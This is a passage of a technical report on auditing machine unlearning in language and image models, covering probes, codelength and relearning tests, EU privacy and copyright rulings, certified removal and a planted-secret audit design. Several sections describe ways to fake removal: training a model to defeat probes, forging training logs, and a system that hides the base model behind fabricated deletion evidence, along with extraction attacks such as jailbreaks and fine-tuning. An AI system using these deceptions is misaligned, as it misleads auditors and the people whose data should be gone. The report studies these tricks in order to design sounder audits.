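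For the small model Pythia-70M, the difference averaged 0.323 across layers. But the same network before training, with random weights, had a difference of 0.188, so the texts and the architecture account for part of the result. In the trained network, the difference peaks at 0.643 in the fourth layer, while in the random one it is largest at the first layer and disappears by the last.

Rupa and Andy also removed the direction that the probe used at the fourth layer. The difference there dropped to 0.161, but the model still recited the texts, which took at most 0.17 more bits per token to encode. The direction therefore seems to mark a text as memorized without being necessary for reciting it. This is further evidence that detecting whether a text was in the training data is a different task from measuring how much of its content the model retains.

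On Pythia-70M, the probe's accuracy at the last layer was 0.929 for the base model and stayed the same after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO. After RMU, it was 0.857. These figures equal 13 and 12 correct answers out of 14, so RMU's apparent advantage could come from a single text.

### Training a model to defeat the probe

A developer can train a model so that a probe no longer works, just as gradient ascent can raise the codelength. Rupa and Andy's unlearning method does this by making memorized texts and their paraphrases look alike along the probe's direction. When they trained a fresh probe on the resulting model, it misclassified every held-out text at the last layer. Reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct, so its 0% accuracy does not show that the information was erased. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the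 accuracy.

Reisizadeh and colleagues train against their more powerful probes at several layers at once. On MUSE's news articles, this reduced verbatim recall after relearning to 26.8, compared with 39.5 for the next best method. On TOFU, the score after relearning was 20.4, the same as for ordinary NPO. The method also lowered the Min-K%++ score of the forgotten texts from −1.8 to −104.6, while every other method left it above −7. Such an extreme value looks like over-unlearning, although the researchers interpret a lower score as better forgetting.

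### Checking that the internal states have changed

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, look for signs that the provider carried out the unlearning at all. They show that a provider can satisfy checks on a model's outputs while leaving its internal state as it was. Three output-based verifiers accepted about 97% of such models on average. Their own verifier runs the base and unlearned models on the same images and measures four kinds of change:

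- which units in the network are most active;
- how far the direction of the hidden state has moved;
- whether the image still has the same nearest neighbours among a set of reference images;
- how close it lies to reference images of its own class, relative to other images.

The verifier makes the same measurements on retained images, because any further training changes a network somewhat. For each measure, it subtracts the average change in the retained images from the average change in the forget set. It then shuffles the images between the two groups many times to see how large a difference could arise by chance. The model passes if the second-largest of the four standardized differences exceeds nearly all the values from the shuffles, so at least two measures must show a clear change.

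Across three image datasets and six unlearning methods, the verifier accepted 98.9% of models that had unlearned a whole class and 94.9% of those that had unlearned individual images. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models. It also usually rejected models that had unlearned the wrong images or had trained further on the requested ones, so it doesn't accept a model just because the model has changed.

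However, Zhou and colleagues count a verdict as correct if the verifier accepts a model on which the provider ran an unlearning method, whether or not the method removed the information. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the verifier accepted 99% of the models that had unlearned one class with SALUN, one of the six methods. Gao and colleagues used the same method, dataset and network design, and their probe still recognized more of the forgotten images in the unlearned network than in a retrained one.

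The verifier can also accept a network that has unlearned only part of the requested data. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues retrained networks after removing only some of the images covered by the request. When they removed three quarters of a class, the verifier still accepted the network 84% of the time.

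## What do privacy and copyright law count as removal?

Lawyers also mean several things by removal. Some rules concern whether the data had any influence on the model, others whether someone could recover its content from the weights, and others only the model's output. These correspond roughly to matching a model retrained without the data, holding no information about the data, and never giving the answer. A developer can comply with one rule and break another, so an auditor has to know which rule a test is meant to check.

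### A request for erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people have their personal data deleted on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. This right is among those people exercise most often, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Article 17 doesn't mention trained models, and there are stricter and looser ways to apply it to them.

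*Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report for the EDPB but not its official position, describes models as compressed versions of their training data and concludes that erasure has to cover both the data and its influence on the model. Retraining the whole model or only the affected shard without the data achieves this. Differential privacy alone doesn't, because it makes each person's contribution small but not zero.

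A test of the finished weights can't prove compliance with this standard. Shrishak notes that two training runs can produce different models from the same data, or similar models from entirely different data. A codelength for the deleted data well below the retrained model's would show that some influence remains, but influence could also remain when the two codelengths are equal.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, is more lenient. Under its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the right extends to the model itself only if the model isn't anonymous. Retraining is then the most effective response, and a developer may batch several requests. The normal deadline is one month, which the developer can extend by two more. If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL recommends filtering the output, provided the developer shows that nobody can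 bypass the filter.

A developer can also refuse some requests. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that correctly describes public figures' roles, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals what someone received for a claim, and the developer must find a solution. The CNIL warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

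If a filter is enough to satisfy Article 17 of the GDPR, then the article governs what the system outputs, and the right test is to question the whole system repeatedly, including with jailbreaks. Every filtered model would fail a relearning test on its weights, because a filter doesn't change them. The CNIL prefers general rules for masking personal data to a blacklist of people who have objected, partly because a blacklist can distort the output enough to reveal who is on it. Over-unlearning can likewise distort the output enough to reveal whose data was removed.

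A person who requests removal may have to supply some of the evidence. The CNIL suggests that a developer could ask them for the prompts that seem to reveal memorized data, such as the opening of an article about them. It also warns that a model may complete such a text from general patterns, so a correct completion isn't enough to show memorization without a comparison.

### When a model counts as anonymous

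The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. In 2024 the Irish authority asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that it isn't, because such data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters. For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data went into training:

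- the likelihood that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model;
- the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Relevant factors include the cost and time an attack takes, the available technology and any other information an attacker could get. If a model passes, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. An authority can still penalize the unlawful training, and if erasing only part of the dataset isn't possible, it may order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model.

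The anonymity test concerns what the model contains, but it is weaker than Deeb and Roger's condition of zero mutual information. A model may contain hidden data and still be anonymous if extracting the data would take unreasonable effort. Whether the data is anonymous can also depend on who holds the model. If a company encrypts a thousand birth years in the weights and keeps the key safe, the years are still personal data for the company, though they might be anonymous for everyone else.

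In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of broader guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October (Inside Privacy, 2026). The draft comes close to adopting the retrained model as a legal standard. In its example, D is the original dataset, D′ is the same dataset without the records of someone called John Smith, and A is the process that turns a dataset into the supposedly anonymous product. An inference about Smith that works equally well from A(D) and A(D′) comes from knowledge about people in general, while one that works only from A(D) comes from Smith's own data.

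The draft includes AI models in its discussion of such products. For a model, A is the training process, so A(D′) is a model retrained without Smith's data. If the developer can't compare its model with the retrained one, perhaps because it has deleted the original data, the draft allows it to show instead that general knowledge would have supported the same inference. A reference model could provide that evidence.

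The draft also treats membership as information about a person. Its example is a supposedly anonymous dataset revealing that someone called Alex belongs to a rowing club. Similarly, a model trained on a clinic's records might reveal that someone was a patient there, even if it contains nothing about their condition. Membership inference and residual knowledge are relevant here, although they are poor measures of how much content a model retains.

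### How unlikely is insignificant?

Neither EDPB document sets a numerical threshold for "insignificant". Under the draft guidelines, an attack counts as successful only if the result is accurate enough, and the attacker confident enough, to tell the person apart from others and treat them differently. If an attacker infers the salaries of a large organization's employees and gets only one right, with no way to tell which, the EDPB considers the attack a failure. By the same reasoning, getting Mara Velden's birth year right once in 128 guesses isn't a success if the attacker can't recognize the right guess.

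Repeated questions can provide that confidence, however. The mildly unlearned model from the first example gives 1962 a probability of 1/8, which saves only 3 bits over the retrained model. But if an attacker asks for the year 100 times, and the model divides the remaining probability evenly among the other years, 1962 will come up about 12 times and each of the other years once or twice. The most frequent answer will be correct about 99% of the time.

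The attacker can then ask the same question about novelists they have just made up. If no year comes up more than five or six times for any of them, the peak at 1962 almost certainly comes from memory. A hundred short questions cost very little, so saving 3 bits on a single fact can be a complete failure in law. (A real model's guesses are less even, so a smaller peak would prove less.)

The size of the attack a developer must consider depends on who can access the model. The EDPB expects more testing of a model that is open to the public than of one that only employees can use. For a chat service, the auditor might try thousands of questions and some prompt optimization. For downloadable weights, the auditor has to include rounding the weights to 4 bits and fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack took less than a day, and I can't see how that could count as unreasonable effort.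 The draft guidelines add that AI agents will probably make such attacks cheaper, and they advise against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation.

An attacker may also have an old copy of the model. Wu and colleagues recovered more deleted text by comparing the models before and after retraining than by using the old model alone. The CNIL recommends that developers encourage recipients to delete earlier versions and, if necessary, oblige them by contract to use the current one. This helps when customers cooperate, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have downloaded.

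The likelihood must also be insignificant for every person in the data, so an average over the forget set is the wrong statistic. If an unlearning method removes 199 biographies and leaves one intact, its average score will be excellent, but the model will still fail this requirement.

Testing a random sample doesn't solve this. Suppose an auditor attacks the data of 1,000 randomly chosen people and recovers nothing. If the attack worked on 0.3% of people, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The auditor can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 0.3%, which still allows for nearly 30,000 victims in a training set with ten million people. It makes more sense to test the people most at risk. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) says that models tend to memorize rare and duplicated records first.

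The CNIL recommends trying attacks on a model in order of increasing difficulty. Its list of possible tests includes a measure of how much the architecture can memorize, and the EDPB suggests documenting the ratio of training data to parameters. Morris and colleagues' estimate of capacity per parameter could be included in that documentation, though it can't show that a model retains none of a particular person's data. Both authorities accept that resisting one attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist others.

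No European authority seems to have published a decision ordering a developer to remove a particular person's data from a language model's weights. The CNIL says it may require a developer to retrain or withdraw a model after a serious incident. In *PANAME* (2025), the CNIL announced that it and three partners are developing a tool for privacy audits of models.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

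Copyright law treats the weights differently because it restricts making and distributing copies. In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether a model is or contains a copy, and they reached opposite results.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). The remaining claim was secondary infringement, which concerns importing or distributing an "infringing copy". The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that a model could in principle be an "article" under this law, even though it is intangible. But the claim failed because the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The judge held that although training on the images had altered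 the weights, it didn't turn them into a copy, which in this report's terms is influence without content.

The Munich Regional Court decided the other case on 11 November. GEMA, the German music rights society, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that memorizing them was itself an act of reproduction. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that storing the lyrics in the parameters and reproducing them in the output each break the law.

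The model had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court reasoned that they were too long and complex for this to be coincidence. This is an informal version of the argument from short descriptions. Suppose a lyric has 200 tokens, and a model that had never seen it would need 5 bits per token, or 1,000 bits in total, to encode it. A request of 15 tokens takes at most 225 bits. The compression ratio is above 13 lyric tokens per request token, which exceeds the break-even point of 3, so at least 775 bits must have come from the model.

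Both courts asked what the model contained, and much of the difference between their rulings comes from the evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that the chatbot recited, while the London court made no finding that the weights held any of Getty's photographs. The London judge's description of the weights may be too broad to apply to image generators in general. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. Searching a model for particular works, with matched controls, would be more informative than a general account of what weights are.

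The two rulings also have different consequences for unlearning. According to Mondaq, the London judge said that a model stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy, so successful removal would presumably be enough. A filter wouldn't be enough in Munich, because the lyrics would still be stored in the model. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court acknowledged that removing training data from a model is hard but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The court didn't settle what happens if a lyric comes back only after somebody retrains the model. By its reasoning, the weights might still contain a copy, but the lyrics in that case could be reproduced without retraining.

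Neither judgment was final. The case summary lists an appeal in the GEMA case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges also mentioned a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, that could clarify the underlying questions. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

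Getty argues on appeal that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, and that it is enough that making the model would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK. If that is right, infringement depends on how the model was made, and a model could infringe even if it contained no recoverable part of any photograph. Neither a compression test nor an extraction test could then show that a model doesn't infringe. The effect might be limited in practice. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version puts the weights in the UK, so the argument presumably wouldn't apply to a model on foreign servers.

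### Orders to destroy the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a much blunter remedy against companies that obtained data wrongfully, requiring them to delete the models or algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models derived from customers' images under a 2023 settlement over face recognition in its shops.

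These orders apply to anything the data influenced, in the broadest sense. The Everalbum order covered anything developed "in whole or in part" with the data. An unlearned model fits that description however little of the data it retains, because the developer made it by modifying a model trained on that data. A student model distilled from the original would probably fit too. A developer may train a new model on lawful data, but must still destroy the old one even if it can prove that model has forgotten the data.

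A measurement could therefore reveal a breach but not prove compliance. Suppose a wrongly collected dataset contained a random nine-digit number that appeared nowhere else. If the company's next model gave that number an exposure of 29.9 bits, that would be strong evidence that the company had not started afresh. A low exposure would not prove that it had, since a model can be derived from data without memorizing any particular number in it.

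### Hazardous knowledge

No law or published safety framework seems to require a developer to remove hazardous knowledge from a model and verify that it is gone. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act mentions filtering the training data, but only as one example of a safety measure. US state laws on the most capable models mostly require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The frameworks of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Refusals, filters, monitoring and keeping the weights secure can all count as safeguards, even if the knowledge remains in the model.

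The question in these frameworks is how much the model would help someone do harm. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that even this version didn't reach the "High" threshold in its framework. The relevant measurements are therefore how well the model performs after a determined attack and how much training it takes to reach that performance, compared with a model that never learned the material.

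Such a test can give a different result from a test of removal. A model may pass even though it retains a good deal of hazardous biology, because that knowledge adds too little to what people can already find. A model that learned none of it may fail because it can look the information up with a search tool.

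## What could a certificate of removal rest on?

A certificate of removal is a claim about a model that somebody other than the developer can check. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as an update to the model together with a certificate for that update. It adds that experimental results help but aren't enough alone when the data is private. A developer could base a certificate on evidence of how it made the model, a mathematical guarantee, or tests of the finished model. The claims these support get weaker in that order.

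### Evidence from the training process

A developer that retrains from scratch can claim that the deleted documents played no part in making the model. Sharded training supports the same claim with less computation. If the claim is true, nobody needs to search the weights for traces of the documents.

The hard part is proving that the retraining took place. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the weights can't serve as proof, because the same weights can arise with or without the deleted data. Each training step averages the updates from a batch of examples, and averages over large batches are much alike. A developer could therefore take the log of the original training run and replace every batch that contained the deleted data with another that produces almost the same update. The log would then describe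 a run that never used the data but still ended in the old, unchanged weights.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To forge a step, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after the forged step differed from the real ones by only about 10⁻⁶. Even when they drew from just 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the difference stayed below 10⁻⁴. They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm, and that an outsider has to be able to inspect the run.

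Their argument rules out proving removal from the weights, but the weights can still disprove it. Honest training on the retain set has a probability below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ of producing weights that shorten a list of a thousand random birth years by 5,000 bits, though some dataset without the biographies might in principle lead to such weights.

Forged logs are also easier to catch than the digit experiment suggests. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much the weights vary when someone simply repeats a training step. An auditor who set the tolerance at the level of this noise would reject existing forgeries, whose error is often several orders of magnitude larger. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove under fairly mild assumptions that data able to imitate a given update is very rare. For a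 tolerance t, the volume of such data shrinks at least as fast as t^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the update. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times tighter makes the bound ten billion times smaller. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which statistical checks on the batches might detect.

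Neither result excludes a cleverer forgery. Suliman and colleagues only conjecture that finding an exact one with valid training examples is computationally infeasible.

An auditor can remove much of the motive for forgery by choosing the initial weights and the data order after the deletion request arrives. The old log starts from different weights, so the developer would have to do a whole new training run even to forge a log. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. It also adds defences against two known ways of forging batches.

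Verifying the computation does not establish where the data came from, as Thudi and colleagues point out. The retain set may hold a second copy of the biography under another title, or text written by the base model that repeats it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed. Process evidence therefore supports a claim only about the listed documents, and the value of that claim depends on how complete the list is.

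### A guarantee in bits

If retraining costs too much, a developer might instead guarantee that no test could do much better on the unlearned model than on a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call this ε-certified removal. For every set T of possible models, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε.

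The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. T could be, for example, the set of models that answer "1962" when asked for Velden's birth year. Retraining itself gives ε = 0.

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the limit into bits. The log-likelihood ratio can't exceed ε/ln 2, or about 1.44ε bits, so even someone who studies all the weights gets at most that much evidence that the model once had the data. For a birth year drawn from 64, the guarantee also limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε/64:

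| ε | Limit in bits | Highest chance of guessing the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.44 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 4.33 | 31% |
| 4.16 | 6 | 100% |

At ε = 4.16, all 6 bits of the year can remain under the guarantee, so it gives the year no protection. The counting argument about short descriptions weakens in the same way, because the limit on the chance of saving more than c bits rises from 2^(−c) to 2^(−c + 1.44ε).

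A looser version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, adds a small probability δ to each side of the comparison:

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. The limit of 1.44ε bits no longer holds in every case. A method that retrained properly but published the deleted record with probability δ would satisfy this definition with ε = 0. A certificate with δ = 0.01 could therefore allow one deleted record in a hundred to leak completely.

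Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a record was used in training. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each record has its own weight. Without the record, that weight is exactly zero, so if unlearning only shrinks it to 0.001, anyone who inspects the weights can tell that the record was there. Their method therefore adds a random term to the training loss from the start. When a deletion request comes in, a single correction removes most of the record's influence, and the randomness hides the rest. The worst-case remainder grows in proportion to the number of deletions. If the first deletion uses up an ε of 0.01, a hundred deletions use up 1, and at some point the developer has to retrain.

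Differential privacy, which limits each record's influence during training, also satisfies the definition, without requiring the developer to change the model afterward. But the limits add up over a group, so a thousand biographies with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of 100, which allows up to 144 bits. Guo and colleagues note that most models trained this way lose a good deal of accuracy even when ε is large.

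None of this yet works for large language models. Guo and colleagues' guarantee covers linear models with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and a language model's loss isn't convex. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that the bounds from differential privacy degrade in models of this size and that no formal method offers practical guarantees for them. Ren and colleagues class most unlearning methods for large models as non-certifiable. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that certified methods also tend to restrict the original training, so a developer can't add the guarantee to a model already trained in the ordinary way. The same paper suggests that the result of unlearning depends partly on the path that training took, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

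A guarantee can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test such guarantees by experiment. In each run, they train a model with a randomly chosen half of a pool of candidate batches, then unlearn that half, leaving the other half unused. An attacker then guesses which batches were used, and the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε.

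One method's proof assumes a convex loss. On an image classifier, whose loss is not convex, the method's ε was at least 142.5, or about 206 bits, the highest lower bound in the study. Gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning, which has no guarantee, had a lower bound of 79.5. Two methods whose proofs cover such networks had lower bounds near zero at their stricter settings.

These figures aren't directly comparable. The uncertified methods were tested using guesses about 4,500 single images, while a certified method called model clipping was tested using guesses about six large batches, where there were only 20 possible answers. Model clipping also scored about zero when its noise was set for an ε of 100,000, so the test could have missed a lot. In a small model trained on Shakespeare, gradient ascent scored only 0.17. A score near zero can't establish a claimed ε, though an audit like this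 can refute one.

### What tests can support

A developer that has neither retrained the model nor used a certified method can rely only on tests. A certificate based on tests can claim only that specified attacks, with a specified budget, found no more than they would find in a model that was never trained on the data.

The comparison with a never-trained control is essential. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose giving users different evidence, based on how much each text's log-probability per token falls from the base model to the unlearned one. They check whether this fall separates the forget set from the retain set. If the separation isn't clear, they train the model further until the forget set's average code length has risen by about 8.7 bits per token. To hide this change, the final system drafts its answers with the base model and rejects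 drafts that the measure flags. A user would therefore receive what looks like strong evidence of deletion, even though the system still runs the original model. Tiwary and colleagues write that such evidence "can be constructed by design", which is a good reason not to accept it as evidence of removal.

A better audit would combine the measures of description length with attacks and probes, and would settle the conditions beforehand:

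| Test | Access | Never-trained control | Budget to fix in advance | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength | Token probabilities | Several retrained models, or matched texts kept out of training | Texts and ways of asking | Difference from the control, in either direction, is within the controls' own variation |
| Prompt compression | Weights, to compute gradients | The same search on matched unused texts | Search steps and prompt length in bits | No prompt takes fewer bits than its text does under the reference, and scores match the controls' |
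| Relearning codelength | A copy of the weights to train | The same training on unused texts | Examples, batch size, steps and optimizers | For random secrets, no saving above 20 bits |
| Extraction attacks | Weights, plus any earlier version that outsiders hold | The same attacks on a model or texts without the training | Queries, computing time and fine-tuning data | No more recoveries than in the control |
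| Internal probes | Hidden states of the base and unlearned models | The same probes on unused texts of the same kind | Number and size of probes | Accuracy is no further from chance than on the controls |

The budgets should state what each test puts in, and they should be larger for weights that anyone can download.

A clear failure on any of the five tests is enough to refuse the certificate, which raises the risk of false alarms. If each test wrongly fails 1% of clean models, up to 5% of clean models will fail at least one. To keep the total at 1%, each test needs a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and a test that ranks texts against controls then needs at least 499 controls. For prompt searches, that many controls could take 5,000 hours of computing.

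Xue and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field had no standard framework for verification and that a model can pass one check while failing another. A developer could therefore run many tests and publish only those the model passed. To prevent this, an auditor should write down the tests and thresholds before seeing the unlearned model.

### An audit with planted secrets

The following hypothetical audit uses the random halves from Sarmasarkar and colleagues, but with one training run and many secrets. They trained and unlearned a model at least 60 times for each uncertified method, which would be too expensive with a large language model.

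The auditor invents 600 people and gives each a membership code of five characters, drawn at random from 64 symbols, so each code takes 5 × 6 = 30 bits. The auditor picks 300 of the people at random, adds their profiles to the training data, and keeps the other 300 profiles secret. After training, the auditor asks the developer to delete the 300 added profiles, and mixes these requests with genuine ones so that they don't stand out.

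The auditor first measures the codelength of every code, given the person's name, before any relearning. A random draw decided which people went into training, so if the model has lost the data, the two groups' codelengths should differ only by chance. The auditor can shuffle people between the groups many times to see how large a difference chance can produce.

Next come two copies of the unlearned model. One relearns the trained group, the other relearns the unused group, and everything else about the two runs is identical. The auditor counts the bits for each code before the copy trains on it. As in the birth-year example, the count can use the plain 30-bit code until the model becomes helpful, for about 8 extra bits to say when the switch happens. These are four possible results:

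| What unlearning did | Average bits per code before relearning, trained / unused | Total for trained group | Total for unused group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the codes | 31 / 31 | 9,008 | 9,008 |
| Hid all the codes behind one suppression | 38 / 31 | 4,328 | 9,008 |
| Hid each code separately, too strongly | 38 / 31 | 9,008 | 9,008 |
| Hid each code separately, tuned to look normal | 31 / 31 | 9,008 | 9,008 |

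(The model needs 31 bits and not 30 for an unknown code because it hasn't learned that all 64 symbols are equally likely.)

In the second row, relearning lifts the suppression after 40 people, and each of the remaining 260 codes then takes 12 bits. The total is 1,200 + 3,120 + 8 = 4,328 bits, a saving of 4,672 bits over the plain code. This saving exceeds the 20-bit limit, so the model fails. With 95% confidence, the result also rules out any guarantee for the whole group with δ = 0 and ε below about 3,200.

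The unused group is a check on the audit itself. If its codes also compressed by hundreds of bits, either they weren't random or the test had leaked them.

Relearning reveals nothing in the third row, but the first measurement does, because the trained codes take 7 more bits to encode than the unused ones. The auditor can then rank each true code against random alternatives for the same name, as the exposure measure does, and check both ends of the list. The fourth row is identical to the first, so only another kind of attack could distinguish those two models, and there may not be one that works.

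The auditor therefore also attacks the trained group directly, using optimized prompts, repeated sampling and 4-bit rounding of the weights. If this attack recovers none of the 300 codes, the auditor can certify, with 95% confidence, only that it succeeds on fewer than 1% of such people. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require the same result on about 3,000 people.

Even the 1% figure holds only if the 300 trials are independent. If a single suppression mechanism hides all the codes, an attack that fails to lift it fails on every code, so the 300 failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 300.

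The planted people also have to stand in for real ones. *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a common verification method that plants specially marked examples in a user's data and checks whether the model still reacts to the marks. Under approximate unlearning, accuracy on the marked examples falls much faster than accuracy on genuine ones, so the model can stop reacting to the marks while still retaining the real data. Plain invented profiles should behave more like real data than marked images do, but a similar problem could arise. Since facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove, the auditor should plant the profiles in the pretraining data, with the same spread of repetitions as genuine records, which requires planning the audit before the developer trains the model.

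### What the auditor needs access to

Zhou et al. and Xue et al. both warn that dishonest providers can pass some checks, especially those based only on outputs. An auditor therefore needs the base and unlearned weights, the training log, and the freedom to run tests the provider hasn't seen.

The auditor also has to confirm that the model in service is the one that passed. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights can establish that two files are the same, but not whether the system also uses a second model, such as the base model that drafts answers in Tiwary and colleagues' system. The auditor therefore has to inspect the whole system that answers users.

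### Private data and hazardous knowledge

Planted secrets work best for private data. A telephone number, for example, is a string that belongs to one person, and nobody can work it out from the rest of the training data. The auditor knows which string to look for and how many bits it should take to encode if the model has forgotten it. Since data-protection law applies to each person separately, a certificate should report the worst case as well as the average.

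The boundaries of hazardous knowledge are much less clear. The same laboratory technique can be described in many ways, and a model may be able to infer part of it from ordinary textbooks in the retain set, so nobody can write a complete forget set for such knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds that this knowledge is entangled with other abilities, which makes it hard to remove without damaging them.

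In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage spreads, though they used Wikipedia passages rather than hazardous ones. They used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget sets of 50 passages, each set on a single subject. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forgotten passages, 3.6 points for other passages on the same subject, and 2.9 points for unrelated subjects. Nearly a third of the apparent forgetting may therefore have been general damage, which an auditor who tested only the forgotten passages would have counted as removal.

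For hazardous knowledge, it makes more sense to certify that, with stated tools and a stated amount of fine-tuning, the model can do no more than one that never trained on the material. The auditor could also plant an invented skill, such as the made-up language with 100 grammar rules, and check whether the unlearning method removes it.

Leaving the material out of training may not be enough to meet that standard. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the released model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the earlier K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to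 19%, but the released model kept 83% of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more post-training. Cutting material from the added training couldn't remove anything K3 already knew, which is one reason so much remained. Another is that the added training improved the model's general programming, and someone who understands code well can find flaws in it without having read about attacks. A certificate stating that the added training contained no cyberattack material could therefore be true and still give little information about how dangerous the model is.

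Moonshot did train the comparison version, so it knows how much the cuts changed. That version was trained on the material, so it can't serve as a never-trained control. It is more useful as an estimate of what someone could get back by fine-tuning the released weights on similar material. An auditor would have to try that attack before the release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.
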